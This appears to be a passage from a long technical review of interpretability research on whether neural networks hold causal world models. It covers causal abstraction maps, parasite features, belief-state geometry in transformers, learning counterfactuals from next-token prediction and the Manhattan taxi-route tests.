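The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could find it. To test whether such maps can be learned in practice, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network whose complexity they could vary.

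The first task used four short lists of numbers. The network had to classify whether the statements "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" had the same truth value. A small network with three layers of 16 units got more than 99% of cases right. With rotations, the score for an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately dropped considerably in the third layer. A researcher might conclude that the earlier layers represent the two equalities separately and the third has already combined them. With the more complex maps, the score was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence of where the network combines the equalities. The most complex map also scored over 80% on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

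In the second task, language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The high-level model had one inner variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. Only the language models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. But with a non-linear map, the high-level model perfectly matched untrained language models of every size. After training, the scores were lower for the two smallest models, perhaps because their activations had become harder for the map to tell apart.

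The theorem does not cover the untrained models, because it assumes that the network solves the task. Their perfect scores are possible because an interchange score measures the network and the map together. An untrained model's activations still contain the names and their order, and its later layers will output either name if they receive suitable activations. The map can use the names and their order to work out the correct answer, then supply the activations that produce it.

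Not every search succeeded. In the task with four lists, an algorithm that copies the first list into an inner variable scored about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their map was too small to learn the complicated function this would need. When they trained the map on 1,000 examples instead of 1,280,000, it scored over 99% on those examples, presumably by memorising them.

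### New names and untrained networks

One remedy for memorisation is to test the map on inputs unlike the ones it learned from. In the main language experiment, the test sentences were new, but many of the names in them had appeared in the map's training data. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the largest model, with separate sets of names for training and testing the map. They could no longer find a map, even a complex one, that worked on the untrained model. On the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the rotation still did fairly well.

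This is good evidence that the match in the untrained model depended on particular names. But the method depends on the researcher knowing which differences between inputs matter. Testing on new sentences did not expose the problem, and for another task, testing on new names might not either. A flexible map could also learn a general rule for choosing the right name. It would then pass the test on new names even though the map, rather than the network, was computing the answer.

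Another remedy is to compare the score with that of an untrained network, as researchers do with probes. A gap between the scores is informative only if the untrained network is a fair comparison. Its activations may be harder to align for reasons unrelated to the algorithm, in which case the gap would exaggerate what training contributed.

The comparison is most informative with simple maps. For the model with 410 million parameters, the most complex map scored nearly perfectly throughout training, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The score for rotations rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did. Because of this, Sutter and colleagues lean towards the view that networks encode information linearly, but they say they cannot formally justify the inference. The rotations sometimes scored higher than the model, so even the rotations may have learned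 part of the task.

### What a limit on the maps assumes

Allowing only linear maps assumes that the network encodes the variable in a flat subspace, such as a line or a plane. A flat subspace can still contain a curved structure. The circle of weekdays, for example, lies in a plane, so a rotation can isolate it and an interchange can swap the whole plane. But Róbert Csordás and colleagues reported in 2024 that recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, store some sequences nonlinearly. A linear search would miss a variable stored this way, and the low score would wrongly suggest that the network didn't encode it.

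A researcher could instead allow any map but penalise complexity, though she would then have to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Researchers debated the same question about probes and never settled it. The approach also assumes that what is simple by her measure is simple for the network.

Linear maps can also produce false matches. Suppose the adding network has a third unit that holds a, and no later layer uses that unit. The network still adds a and b first. Suppose also that a linear map defines T as the first unit plus the second minus the third, and keeps the second and third units as the other two coordinates.

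| | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | T | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Source (10, 20, 40) | 30 | 40 | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Base with T from the source | 58 | 3 | 1 | 60 | 61 |

With the second and third coordinates fixed, setting T to 60 forces the first unit to 58, and the network outputs 61, as the rival algorithm predicted. The same calculation works for every pair of inputs, so the network gets a perfect score for an algorithm it doesn't use. The map reads a from a unit that has no effect on anything, and changes the output through a different unit. A rotation couldn't do this, because the map has to stretch the space as well as turn it.

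In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) call such a match a parasite feature. It requires one direction that separates the groups of inputs and another that controls the output, even if the network never connects the two. They prove that an invertible linear map can always join these directions when the groups are far enough apart along the separating direction, relative to the variation within each group. A similar theorem with stricter conditions holds for rotations. Unlike a dormant pathway, the direction that controls the output can be one the network normally uses, so checking for unnatural activations may not reveal the problem.

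They first looked for a feature that no competent model should have, in which the gender of the subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural. In the language model Pythia-1B, they found a map under which swapping "man" for "woman" made plural verbs more likely. The map was a rotation followed by a linear step on only two coordinates.

Their second case was a feature that researchers had seriously proposed. When we add 27 and 64 by hand, we carry a one from the ones column to the tens. If a model has a variable for the carry, replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier searches with rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map found one. In the two-dimensional space the map picked out, problems with and without a carry differed along one diagonal. Moving along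 the other, perpendicular diagonal raised or lowered the answer by 10.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues then removed both dimensions from the model's activations. The model's accuracy at addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% when they removed two dimensions at random. The researchers caution that models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model hardly needs these two dimensions to add.

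When the same kind of map was trained on normal subject-verb agreement for comparison, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects was not at right angles to the one that changed the verb. A researcher with a high interchange score can check both whether the two directions coincide and whether the network does worse without them.

### When two interpretations count as the same

One network can match several algorithms even without parasite features, so a researcher needs to know when two descriptions really differ. For example, any network that implements an algorithm storing a + b also implements one storing −(a + b), since the map only has to flip a sign. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

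Researchers cannot list every such model, so they estimate equivalence from samples. They take two networks and make a variant of each by altering parts that play no role in the task. They then check whether each network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, measuring closeness by how well a linear transformation can turn one set of activations into the other. If the two networks share an interpretation, a network's own variant should be closer to it than the other network is only about half the time.

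After n rounds with two comparisons each, let s be the number of comparisons in which the network's own variant was at least as close. The score, which they call congruity, is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

With 100 rounds, it is 1 if a network's own variant wins 100 of the 200 comparisons, 0.5 if it wins 150, and 0 if it wins all 200.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10. They wrote six programs, four based on sorting the list and two on counting, and built 100 transformers for each. Networks with the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between networks with different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, so the score also reflected how similar the programs were.

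They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Other researchers had already found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between them. If this result holds up, a researcher could study a small model and apply the findings to a larger one that has high congruity with it. In a third experiment, they compared how GPT-2 predicts words in ordinary text with how it names parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens, and higher for closing brackets and end-of-sentence punctuation, which depend mostly on syntax.

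Researchers using this method don't have to propose an algorithm, so they aren't tempted to find the one they proposed. But to make variants of a language model, they must already know which parts matter for the task, and a mistake there would produce variants that work differently. The method also assumes that networks with the same algorithm have linearly related activations. A high score means that two networks probably work alike, but it doesn't show how they work.

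### Observation, intervention and counterfactuals

The strength of a claim about a network should depend on the kind of evidence behind it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts both claims and evidence using Pearl's causal ladder, whose three rungs are the three kinds of question about the hotel levers. Its main example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

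| Rung | Question | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Do certain activations go with refusal? | A probe can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Edits here change refusal on the prompts tested | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work on new attacks |
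| Counterfactual | Would a certain edit have made the model refuse this particular prompt? | It would have done so in this run | The same is true of other prompts |

Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. Even evidence from the right rung may fit several explanations equally well, just as the same observations fit several Markov equivalent graphs. If a steering vector makes a model more polite, researchers can use it to control politeness. To show that the model has a variable for politeness, they would need further evidence, such as the vector working on other kinds of text and combining properly with the rest of the computation. Joshi and colleagues mention a match under causal abstraction as the ideal evidence here, but the false matches above show that such a match also needs checking.

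Joshi and colleagues also labelled 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. About half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. For instance, researchers might report that a probe works and then say that the model "encodes" a concept, or patch a circuit and call it "the" circuit for a behaviour. The figure depends on how strongly one interprets such wording, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that some of it may just be conventional in the field.

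If patching a set of units changes the network's answer, those units are sufficient to change it, but they may not be necessary, because the network may have other routes to the same answer. Joshi and colleagues classify necessity as a counterfactual claim, and they think most such claims can't be verified without carefully controlled data.

That seems too pessimistic about activations. In the hotel, we couldn't tell whether a lamp would have been on with the lever down because the wiring was hidden. A researcher can see all of a network's wiring, so she can rerun the prompt without the units in question and see whether the answer changes. Concepts are harder to test. To learn what the model would have done if it had classified a request as harmless, she needs an edit that changes only that classification, and she can check this only with prompts that differ in harmfulness but are otherwise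 as similar as possible.

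## Whether internal states follow causes or only predictive regularities

Suppose a researcher has shown by careful edits that a network uses one internal state to compute another. The link between the two states might mirror a cause in the world, or it might only mirror a regularity that is useful for prediction. Next-token training often gives a network no reason to prefer the cause. Its expected loss, in bits, is

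H(P) + KL(P‖Q),

where P is the true distribution of the texts, Q is the distribution the network predicts, and H(P) is the uncertainty that no predictor can remove. The loss is lowest when Q equals P, and Markov equivalent graphs can produce the same P. If the texts are reports by the hotel guest who only looks, the lowest possible loss is about 1.47 bits per room, whether the levers are switches or indicators.

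The loss favours the correct causal graph once the training texts report interventions. When a text reports that someone pushed up an indicator lever, a network that treats the levers as switches incurs 0.74 bits of extra loss, which is the divergence of its prediction from the truth. Whether training favours learning causes therefore depends on what the text describes.

People often mention causes before effects, but this order does not ensure that a network learns to predict from causes. *CausalNTP* (2026) models training texts as lists of noisy values from a causal graph, with the causes first or in some other order. Ordinary next-token training did not produce a causal predictor with either order, because predictions got worse when the order at test time was different. To fix this, the paper proposes training the network to make the same prediction from a jumbled list as from one with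 the causes first. If the network also finds the smallest circuit that does this, it will predict each variable from its direct causes and ignore everything else in the list.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) worked out what a predictor of passive data should mirror. They generated texts with hidden Markov models, which are imaginary machines that move at random among hidden states and output a token with each move. A reader sees only the tokens.

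One of their examples is a machine that outputs 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats this forever. It has three hidden states, one for each step of the cycle. Someone who starts reading in the middle doesn't know which state the machine is in, but each new token is evidence about it. Let η be the list of probabilities for the states, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the table that gives, for every pair of states, the chance of moving from the first to the second while outputting x. Bayes' rule then gives the reader's new belief:

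η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾).

The table shows the belief after three short texts.

| Text so far | Next output is always 0 | Next output is always 1 | Next output is random | Chance that the next token is 1 | Chance that the token after it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

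All three beliefs give the same prediction for the next token, but they differ about the token after it. A reader who treated them as one belief would therefore predict later tokens less accurately. Shai and colleagues expected transformers to keep such beliefs distinct, even though they are trained to predict only the next token.

In the main experiment, the machine had three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. Each belief about the hidden state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty that the machine is in a particular state. Reading a token maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle inside it. Each token produces its own smaller triangle, the next token produces triangles within those, and so on. The beliefs that a perfect predictor can reach therefore form a fractal, a shape with similar detail at every scale.

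The researchers trained a transformer on the machine's output and fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional activations to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal in fine detail. The pattern appeared gradually during training, and it held when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and checked it on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief went with which text, the map sent every activation to the middle of the triangle, so the fractal did not come from the fitting.

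A second machine output two random digits and then a third that was 1 if the first two differed and 0 if they matched. Perfect prediction involves 36 beliefs, many of which lead to the same next-token prediction. The distances between the network's states for these beliefs closely followed the distances between the beliefs themselves (R² = 0.95), but followed the differences in next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The whole arrangement appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all layers.

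These networks mirror something not stated in their training texts, so they have learned more than which tokens tend to follow which. But they mirror a reader's uncertainty, which the statistics of the text completely determine. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same texts. They expect a network to mirror the beliefs associated with the smallest of these models, even if a different one generated the texts. In the hotel, the corresponding result would be an internal state for the lamp that stands at 0.9 when the lever is up, whichever of the two causes the other.

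The experiments also leave open how the networks use these beliefs, because the researchers did not test whether the networks update them by something like Bayes' rule. A hand-built transformer predicts the second machine perfectly without encoding the beliefs linearly, so good prediction doesn't require the arrangement they found. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues later studied simple transformers in *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. They found fractals in the intermediate states that resemble those of the perfect predictor but are not the same. They attribute the difference to attention, which they say carries out only a partial version of the Bayesian update because it reads all the earlier tokens in parallel.

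### Separating a process into parts

A causal graph has variables as well as arrows, and a network might learn the variables without learning which way the arrows point. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers learn that a process has separate parts in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They ran five hidden processes side by side and combined their outputs into one token. Three of the processes had three possible outputs each and two had four, which makes 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations. The network received each combination as an arbitrary number, with no sign that it had five components.

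A belief about any one process varies in two dimensions. A network could track every combination of the five processes' states, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or it could track each process separately, which takes only 5 × 2 = 10. Separate tracking loses no information if the processes are independent given the tokens.

Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the trained network's activations. Each of the five processes had its own subspace, nearly at right angles to the others, and this separation was already present in the vectors the network assigns to tokens before its first layer. The network again tracked the processes separately when the researchers linked them in a chain, so that each depended on those before it.

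The researchers then made separate tracking inaccurate by replacing some tokens with random ones. A genuine token is evidence about all five processes, but a random one is evidence about none. Because a reader can't tell which kind has appeared, beliefs about the five processes become linked. At every noise level, the networks still settled at about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they slowly added dimensions and their predictions improved.

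Shai and colleagues compare this to the discovery of a causal graph. The comparison is fair for the graph's variables, because the network separated five sources that no token showed individually, even when separating them made its predictions worse. It doesn't extend to the graph's arrows, because being at right angles is a symmetric relation between two subspaces, so measuring it cannot show which process in the chain depends on which.

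### What robust agents must have learned

A network that had the causal relations wrong could predict its training data perfectly and still fail when someone changed the environment. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that does well under a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment.

In this setting, the environment is a causal Bayesian network. The agent observes some of the variables and makes a decision, and its utility depends on that decision and the state of the environment. A shift is a local intervention, which changes a variable without regard to the values of the others. Setting every lever to "up" and reversing every lever are both examples. A shift can also be mixed, meaning that each of several interventions happens with some probability. The agent knows which shift has occurred but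 gets no practice under it. Its regret is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of what the best possible decisions would bring.

If the agent has no regret under any mixture of local interventions, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities for all variables that affect its utility. If its regret is at most δ, its decisions determine an approximate model, which may lack weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to δ while δ is small. Richens and Everitt also prove that an agent with a good causal model can always find decisions with low regret.

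The proof works by finding the shifts at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent bets on whether a hotel lamp is on, without seeing the lamp or the lever, and wins one point if it is right. With probability q someone pushes the lever up, and otherwise someone unplugs the lamp. The chance that the lamp is on is then

q × P(B=1 | do(A=1)),

and the best bet changes from "off" to "on" when this passes one half. If the levers are switches, that happens at q = 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. If they are indicators, "on" is never the better bet, and the two bets become equally good only at q = 1. A researcher can therefore raise q, note where the agent changes its bet, and divide 0.5 by that value to get the probability of a lit lamp after someone pushes the lever. If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.05 points, it might change its bet anywhere from q = 0.53 to q = 0.58, and her estimate could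 lie anywhere between 0.86 and 0.95. The full proof combines many such turning points to recover the rest of the graph, including variables that the agent never observes.

The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the part of the environment that the agent's utility depends on, which is true of a bet or a diagnosis but not of a move in a game. Richens and Everitt expect that they could drop this assumption, which mainly simplifies the proofs. The theorem also assumes that at least some shifts change which decision is best. It has exceptions that depend on an exact coincidence, such as a variable that affects how much the utility varies but not its average.

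In 2025, Jonathan Richens and three colleagues proved a related result for agents whose actions do change the environment. If an agent can achieve a wide range of many-step goals, its policy contains enough information to recover the probability of each outcome of each action. These probabilities model the effects of the agent's own actions, and can leave out causal relations among other variables.

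These theorems are about the agent's decisions, not the internal states that structural theories describe. An enormous table listing the best bet for every shift would satisfy the first theorem, although nothing in it would have the structure of the graph. Such a table would be hard to learn, so the result still gives researchers a reason to look for a causal model inside a robust agent. The condition is also very demanding, because it covers interventions on every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer shifts to have some of the causal knowledge, but they have no theorem for that case.

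The theorem also does not imply that training will produce a robust agent. If the training data do not determine the direction of an arrow, no training method can guarantee good decisions after a shift. Data from a changed environment can determine the direction even when they are incomplete. For example, suppose someone has pushed up every lever in the hotel. A guest who sees only the lamps will find 90% of them on if the levers are switches and 50% if the levers are indicators.

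Richens and Everitt see the edits to Othello-GPT as a sign of something much like a causal model, because the network's predictions stayed correct on boards that no legal game could reach. But Othello is an easy case, because the moves in most of the training games were random choices among the legal ones, so no hidden factor influenced both a move and the board that followed. The same consequences then follow whether one observes a move or makes it, so a network can learn what moves do just by predicting them.

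### A network trained on descriptions of interventions

Judea Pearl has argued that networks trained to predict passively collected data can learn associations but not the effects of interventions or the answers to counterfactual questions. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, reply that passively received data can still describe interventions. For example, in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Alice drinks from a bottle and shrinks. Before eating a cake, she works out what she could do if it made her larger or smaller.

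To test whether prediction could be enough, they generated texts in an artificial language from 59,049 SCMs. Each has four variables, defined by

Vⱼ = Uⱼ + wⱼⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼVᵢ, where the sum runs over all i < j.

Uⱼ is a small amount of random noise, wⱼⱼ is a constant, and wᵢⱼ is the effect of Vᵢ on Vⱼ. Each of the ten weights is −1, 0 or 1, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible SCMs. Every SCM has a four-letter name, such as ARTQ.

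The texts are either data strings or inference strings. A data string contains the name of an SCM, up to two interventions and one noisy sample of the resulting values. An inference string contains the name, one or two observations and up to two interventions, followed by the correct counterfactual answer for each variable, as an average and a standard deviation. For example, suppose V₂ = U₂ + 1 + V₁, where U₂ is the noise, and the observed values are V₁ = 2 and V₂ = 3.2. The noise must have been 0.2, so V₂ would have been 1.2 if V₁ had been 0.

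Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained a 12-layer transformer to predict the next token of these strings. For 1,000 randomly chosen SCMs, the training set included only data strings. They then tested the model on counterfactual questions about both these SCMs and the rest.

| SCMs | Average error of the network | Average error when always guessing the overall mean |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of string in training | 0.017 | 2.340 |
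| Data strings only | 0.016 | 2.237 |

The network did as well on SCMs for which it had never seen a counterfactual answer as on the others, so it cannot have memorised those answers. Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that it must have learned a general method of counterfactual inference from some SCMs and applied it to structures it had discovered in others. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, study one step of such a method separately. In their regression task, a language model can predict accurately only if it infers the noise from the prompt and copies it to the changed case.

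Next, Butkus and Kriegeskorte looked for the weights of the SCMs in the activations at the last letter of the name. They trained linear probes on 57,049 SCMs and tested them on 1,000 others. The network had seen both kinds of string for all of these SCMs. Guessing would be right a third of the time. In layer 7, the probes got the constant for V₁ right every time, the effect of V₁ on V₂ 76% of the time, and the effect of V₁ on V₄ 45% of the time. The network's answers were much more accurate than this, so it must also hold information about the weights in a form, or at a position in the text, that these probes missed.

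Finally, they edited the activations. In the worked example, the network answers a question about ARTQ, in which V₁ has no effect on V₂. They adjusted the activations in layer 3 until the probe decoded an effect of 1. The network's answers for all four variables then matched the correct answers for an SCM with that extra arrow. Unlike the Othello edits, which changed the state of a square, this edit changed a relation between two variables, which is the kind of evidence that matters most for a structural theory. However, this is a single example, and in layer 3 the linear probes identified that weight only 40% of the time. In a thread about the work, Butkus (2025) refers to more quantitative results in the full paper.

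The experiment refutes the claim that a network trained only to predict text can never answer counterfactual questions correctly. It doesn't show that a network can learn causal structure from observations alone, because the data strings describe interventions and label each one with a special token. For more than 98% of the structural causal models (SCMs), the training text also contained correct counterfactual answers. Ordinary writing seldom marks so clearly whether someone observed a variable's value or set it.

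The SCMs are also limited in design, because an arrow can run only from a lower-numbered variable to a higher-numbered one. V₁ may affect V₂, but V₂ never affects V₁. The network had to learn whether each arrow exists and whether its effect is positive or negative, but the direction was the same in every SCM. Because the order was fixed, observations without interventions would have been enough to work out the weights. A harder test would include SCMs with arrows in either direction and give the network only observations for some of them. The theory predicts that the network would fail to tell equivalent graphs apart in those cases.

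### Evidence about a common cause

In that language, every variable that matters appears by name, but much of what explains a real text is never stated or appears only later. *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) studied how a network infers a cause from its effects before the cause appears in the text.

The texts consist of groups of three symbols. In each group, a parent variable X is + or − with equal probability, and each of two children, Y₁ and Y₂, matches X with probability p. The three symbols appear in random order, so a symbol's position doesn't indicate its causal role. There are three contexts, with p = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and each has its own six symbols.

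For p = 0.8, if one child is +, the odds that the parent is + are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If both children are +, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the children disagree, the odds return to even. On a logarithmic scale, each child adds or subtracts the same amount, λ = log(p/(1 − p)).

The researchers trained 45 tiny transformers with 4,051 parameters each. In one of the three contexts, which varied by network, they never trained the network to predict the parent after both children. It could get these cases right only by applying what it had learned in the other two contexts. The networks were less accurate on these cases than on others, but much better than a random baseline. They almost always identified the parent as the missing variable, but their predictions of its value were not confident enough when the children agreed.

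The mechanism has two steps. Each symbol's vector contains one part for the variable (X, Y₁ or Y₂) and a smaller part for the value (+ or −). Attention roughly averages the vectors for the two symbols so far. If the children agree, the average keeps their shared value part, and if they disagree, the value parts cancel. At this stage the network has recorded the direction of the evidence but not its amount.

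A later step, layer normalisation, supplies the amount by dividing each vector by a measure of its overall size. The three variable parts add up to zero, so the average of any two is half as long as the third and points the opposite way. In a simplified version, the value part has length 1 and the variable part, at right angles to it, has length 3. After one child, the total length is √(1 + 9) ≈ 3.16, and normalisation reduces the value part to 0.32. After two children that agree, the total is √(1 + 2.25) ≈ 1.80, and the value part becomes 0.55. The second child makes the evidence about 1.75 times as strong. Bayes' rule requires a factor of 2, which this mechanism approaches as the variable part gets longer. In the context with the missing cases, the vectors shrank only 67% as much as in the others, which explains the lack of confidence.

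To find out whether this state works as a belief about the parent, Mohammadpour and Franke moved it up and down while the network ran. If it does, the prediction for the second child should change together with the prediction for the parent, in the proportion

2P(Y=+) − 1 = (2p − 1)(2P(X=+) − 1).

If p = 0.8, an edit that raises the parent's probability of being + to 0.9 should raise the child's to 0.74. The networks' predictions followed this relation across the whole range of edits, most closely in the context with the strongest dependence. One edit had the right effect on two predictions, which is better evidence for an internal structure than a correct answer to a single question.

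The networks partly distinguish a common cause from other explanations. If the two children were also directly linked, one would still help to predict the other once the parent was known. With the parent known, however, changing one child's value barely changed the networks' prediction for the other, while changing the parent's value shifted that prediction by 0.56 on average, close to the correct 0.60. So the networks' predictions relate the children only through the parent.

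A chain in which Y₁ causes X and X causes Y₂ would produce the same texts as a common cause, in which X causes both Y₁ and Y₂. Mohammadpour and Franke accept that X's precise causal role cannot be recovered in their setup. The two graphs differ in what would happen if someone set Y₁ to +. The probability that X is + would stay at 50% under a common cause but rise in the chain. The training texts contain no interventions, so a network can't learn from them which graph is right. Editing the network's internal belief about X can't reveal this either, because the edit has the same effect as giving the network more evidence about X.

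### Reading causal graphs from attention

Some researchers try to read causal structure directly from a trained network. In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024) interpret the attention mechanism of GPT models causally and propose using it to extract a causal graph from any input sequence, with a confidence score for the graph.

The interpretation depends on strong assumptions. It treats the tokens of a sequence as the variables and gives each sequence its own causal model, or one for each attention head in the last layer. It also assumes that adding tokens does not change the causal relations among the earlier ones. Rohekar and colleagues note that people usually assume one causal structure for a whole domain. For example, a hotel has the same wiring no matter which sentence describes it, or whether that sentence mentions the lamp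 or the lever first.

Mohammadpour and Franke object that work of this kind fails to distinguish causal links between states within the model from causal links in the process that produced the data. In the experiments they discuss, which include an earlier study by Rohekar's group, each token depended only on the token a fixed number of places before it. Learned attention to that position matched the true process only because the designers had always put the cause there. Mohammadpour and Franke therefore shuffled the symbols in their own texts.

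Math and Lienhart (2026), in *Your autoregressive model already reveals the causal graph*, start from the network's predictions instead of its attention. They argue that a next-token predictor implicitly learns which events are conditionally independent, and they prove that reducing the prediction loss also reduces an upper bound on the error in the causal graph that their method recovers. On simulated data and on diagnostic logs from vehicles, the method beat the best existing one by more than 20 points on F1, a combined measure of missed and false links. Their data are sequences of events, such as fault codes, so no arrow can run from a later event to an earlier one. This removes much of the difficulty, because equivalent graphs often differ only in the direction of their arrows. Word order in a text does not restrict the arrows in this way.

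Other evidence suggests caution even with time-series data. *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)* examines a Mamba network trained only to predict the next step of a series. Multiplying two of its weight matrices seemed to recover Granger-causal structure, and early tests suggested that this was also true of other kinds of network, but only a much narrower result held up after a series of controls. In any case, Granger causality is defined by prediction, since one series Granger-causes another if its past helps predict the other's future. Two series with a hidden common cause can meet that definition even when neither affects the other.

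### Causal parrots

Large language models answer many causal questions correctly, and some of their training text describes interventions. Matej Zečević and colleagues argued in 2023 that the correct answers don't show that the models have the kind of causal knowledge Pearl's theory describes. Texts contain statements about causes, such as "smoking causes cancer", as well as descriptions of events. A model can learn which of these statements go together the same way it learns any other pattern of words. It can correctly answer whether giving up smoking would lower someone's risk of cancer because many people have written that it would. Zečević and colleagues call such models "causal parrots".

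This argument is a causal version of the view that text statistics explain the resemblance between a network and the world. It gives a reason to treat correct answers to familiar questions as weak evidence that a network represents causes. Butkus and Kriegeskorte answer it for their own network by using held-out structural causal models, because no text contained the answers the network had to give. A defender of the argument could reply that the training text was close to a textbook, with data about every system and solved exercises for nearly all of them. But working out new answers by combining a general method with a particular structure is more than repeating what others have written.

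Where the knowledge came from doesn't settle the question either. Most people also learned that smoking causes cancer by hearing or reading it, and they can still use the fact to reason about cases nobody has described to them. Under structural theories, the answer depends on how the model stores and uses what it has learned. If it has one internal link from smoking to cancer, editing that link should change its answers to many questions, including what to expect of a smoker, what quitting would do, and whether a particular patient would have fallen ill without smoking. If it has only stored separate sentences, an edit that changes one answer may leave the others unchanged.

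Changing one arrow in ARTQ corrected the answers for four variables, which passes a small version of this test. The common-cause networks passed another when two predictions moved together. Both results come from small transformers trained on artificial languages. Butkus lists real language models and more complex causal structures among the open questions, and Mohammadpour and Franke caution that their results don't transfer directly to large models. A large model is trained on far more descriptions of interventions than either network, which makes causal structure more useful to learn, but also on far more ready-made answers it could repeat instead.

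## Whether the structure holds up on new tasks and over long sequences

If a network's internal states mirror part of the world, they should help with more than its training task. Someone with an accurate map of a city can plan a detour, even if she has only used it to walk to work. Researchers have therefore taken networks that do well on their training task and tested them on related tasks, and many of these networks fail.

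A network that fails may lack the structure and rely on shortcuts, have only part of the structure, or have a sound structure that it doesn't use in the new task. The robustness theorem doesn't rule out the last possibility, because it shows that a robust agent must have a causal model, not that every network with a causal model is robust.

### A street map from taxi directions

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known failure in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and trained transformers from scratch on taxi routes. Each route gave an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north, northwest, east". One training set contained shortest routes, another variations on them, and a third random walks. The networks' top choice for the next turn was legal almost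 100% of the time.

A network can pass that test without a map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a simplified Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

They based a stricter test on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which concerns systems with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. It implies that for any two different states, some sequence of moves is possible from one but not from the other. That sequence may be long, so checking one move at a time can miss the difference. In the taxi data, a state consists of the current intersection and the destination. A network accepts a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 0.01. There are two metrics:

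- Sequence compression uses two routes that lead to the same state. Suppose "north, east" and "east, north" end at the same corner. If the network accepts "east, south" after one but not after the other, it fails for that pair. The score is the share of pairs it passes.
- Sequence distinction uses two routes that lead to different states. Suppose both corners have a street going north, but "north, west" is possible only from the first. Recall is the share of such distinguishing continuations that the network also accepts only after the first route. Precision is the share of the network's own distinguishing continuations that are correct.

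Vafa and colleagues also added detours. At each step, with a set probability, they replaced the network's choice with its lowest-ranked legal turn, always keeping the destination reachable.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction (precision / recall) | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
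| Varied shortest | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

Without detours, the first network found the shortest route 97% of the time. Large language models from the same period showed a similar contrast on seating-arrangement puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues allowed only one answer, but its compression score was 0.21.

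Finally, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the routes that the random-walk network produced. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The resulting map contained streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. A map built from correct routes, with random mistakes added at the network's own error rate, was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the street map.

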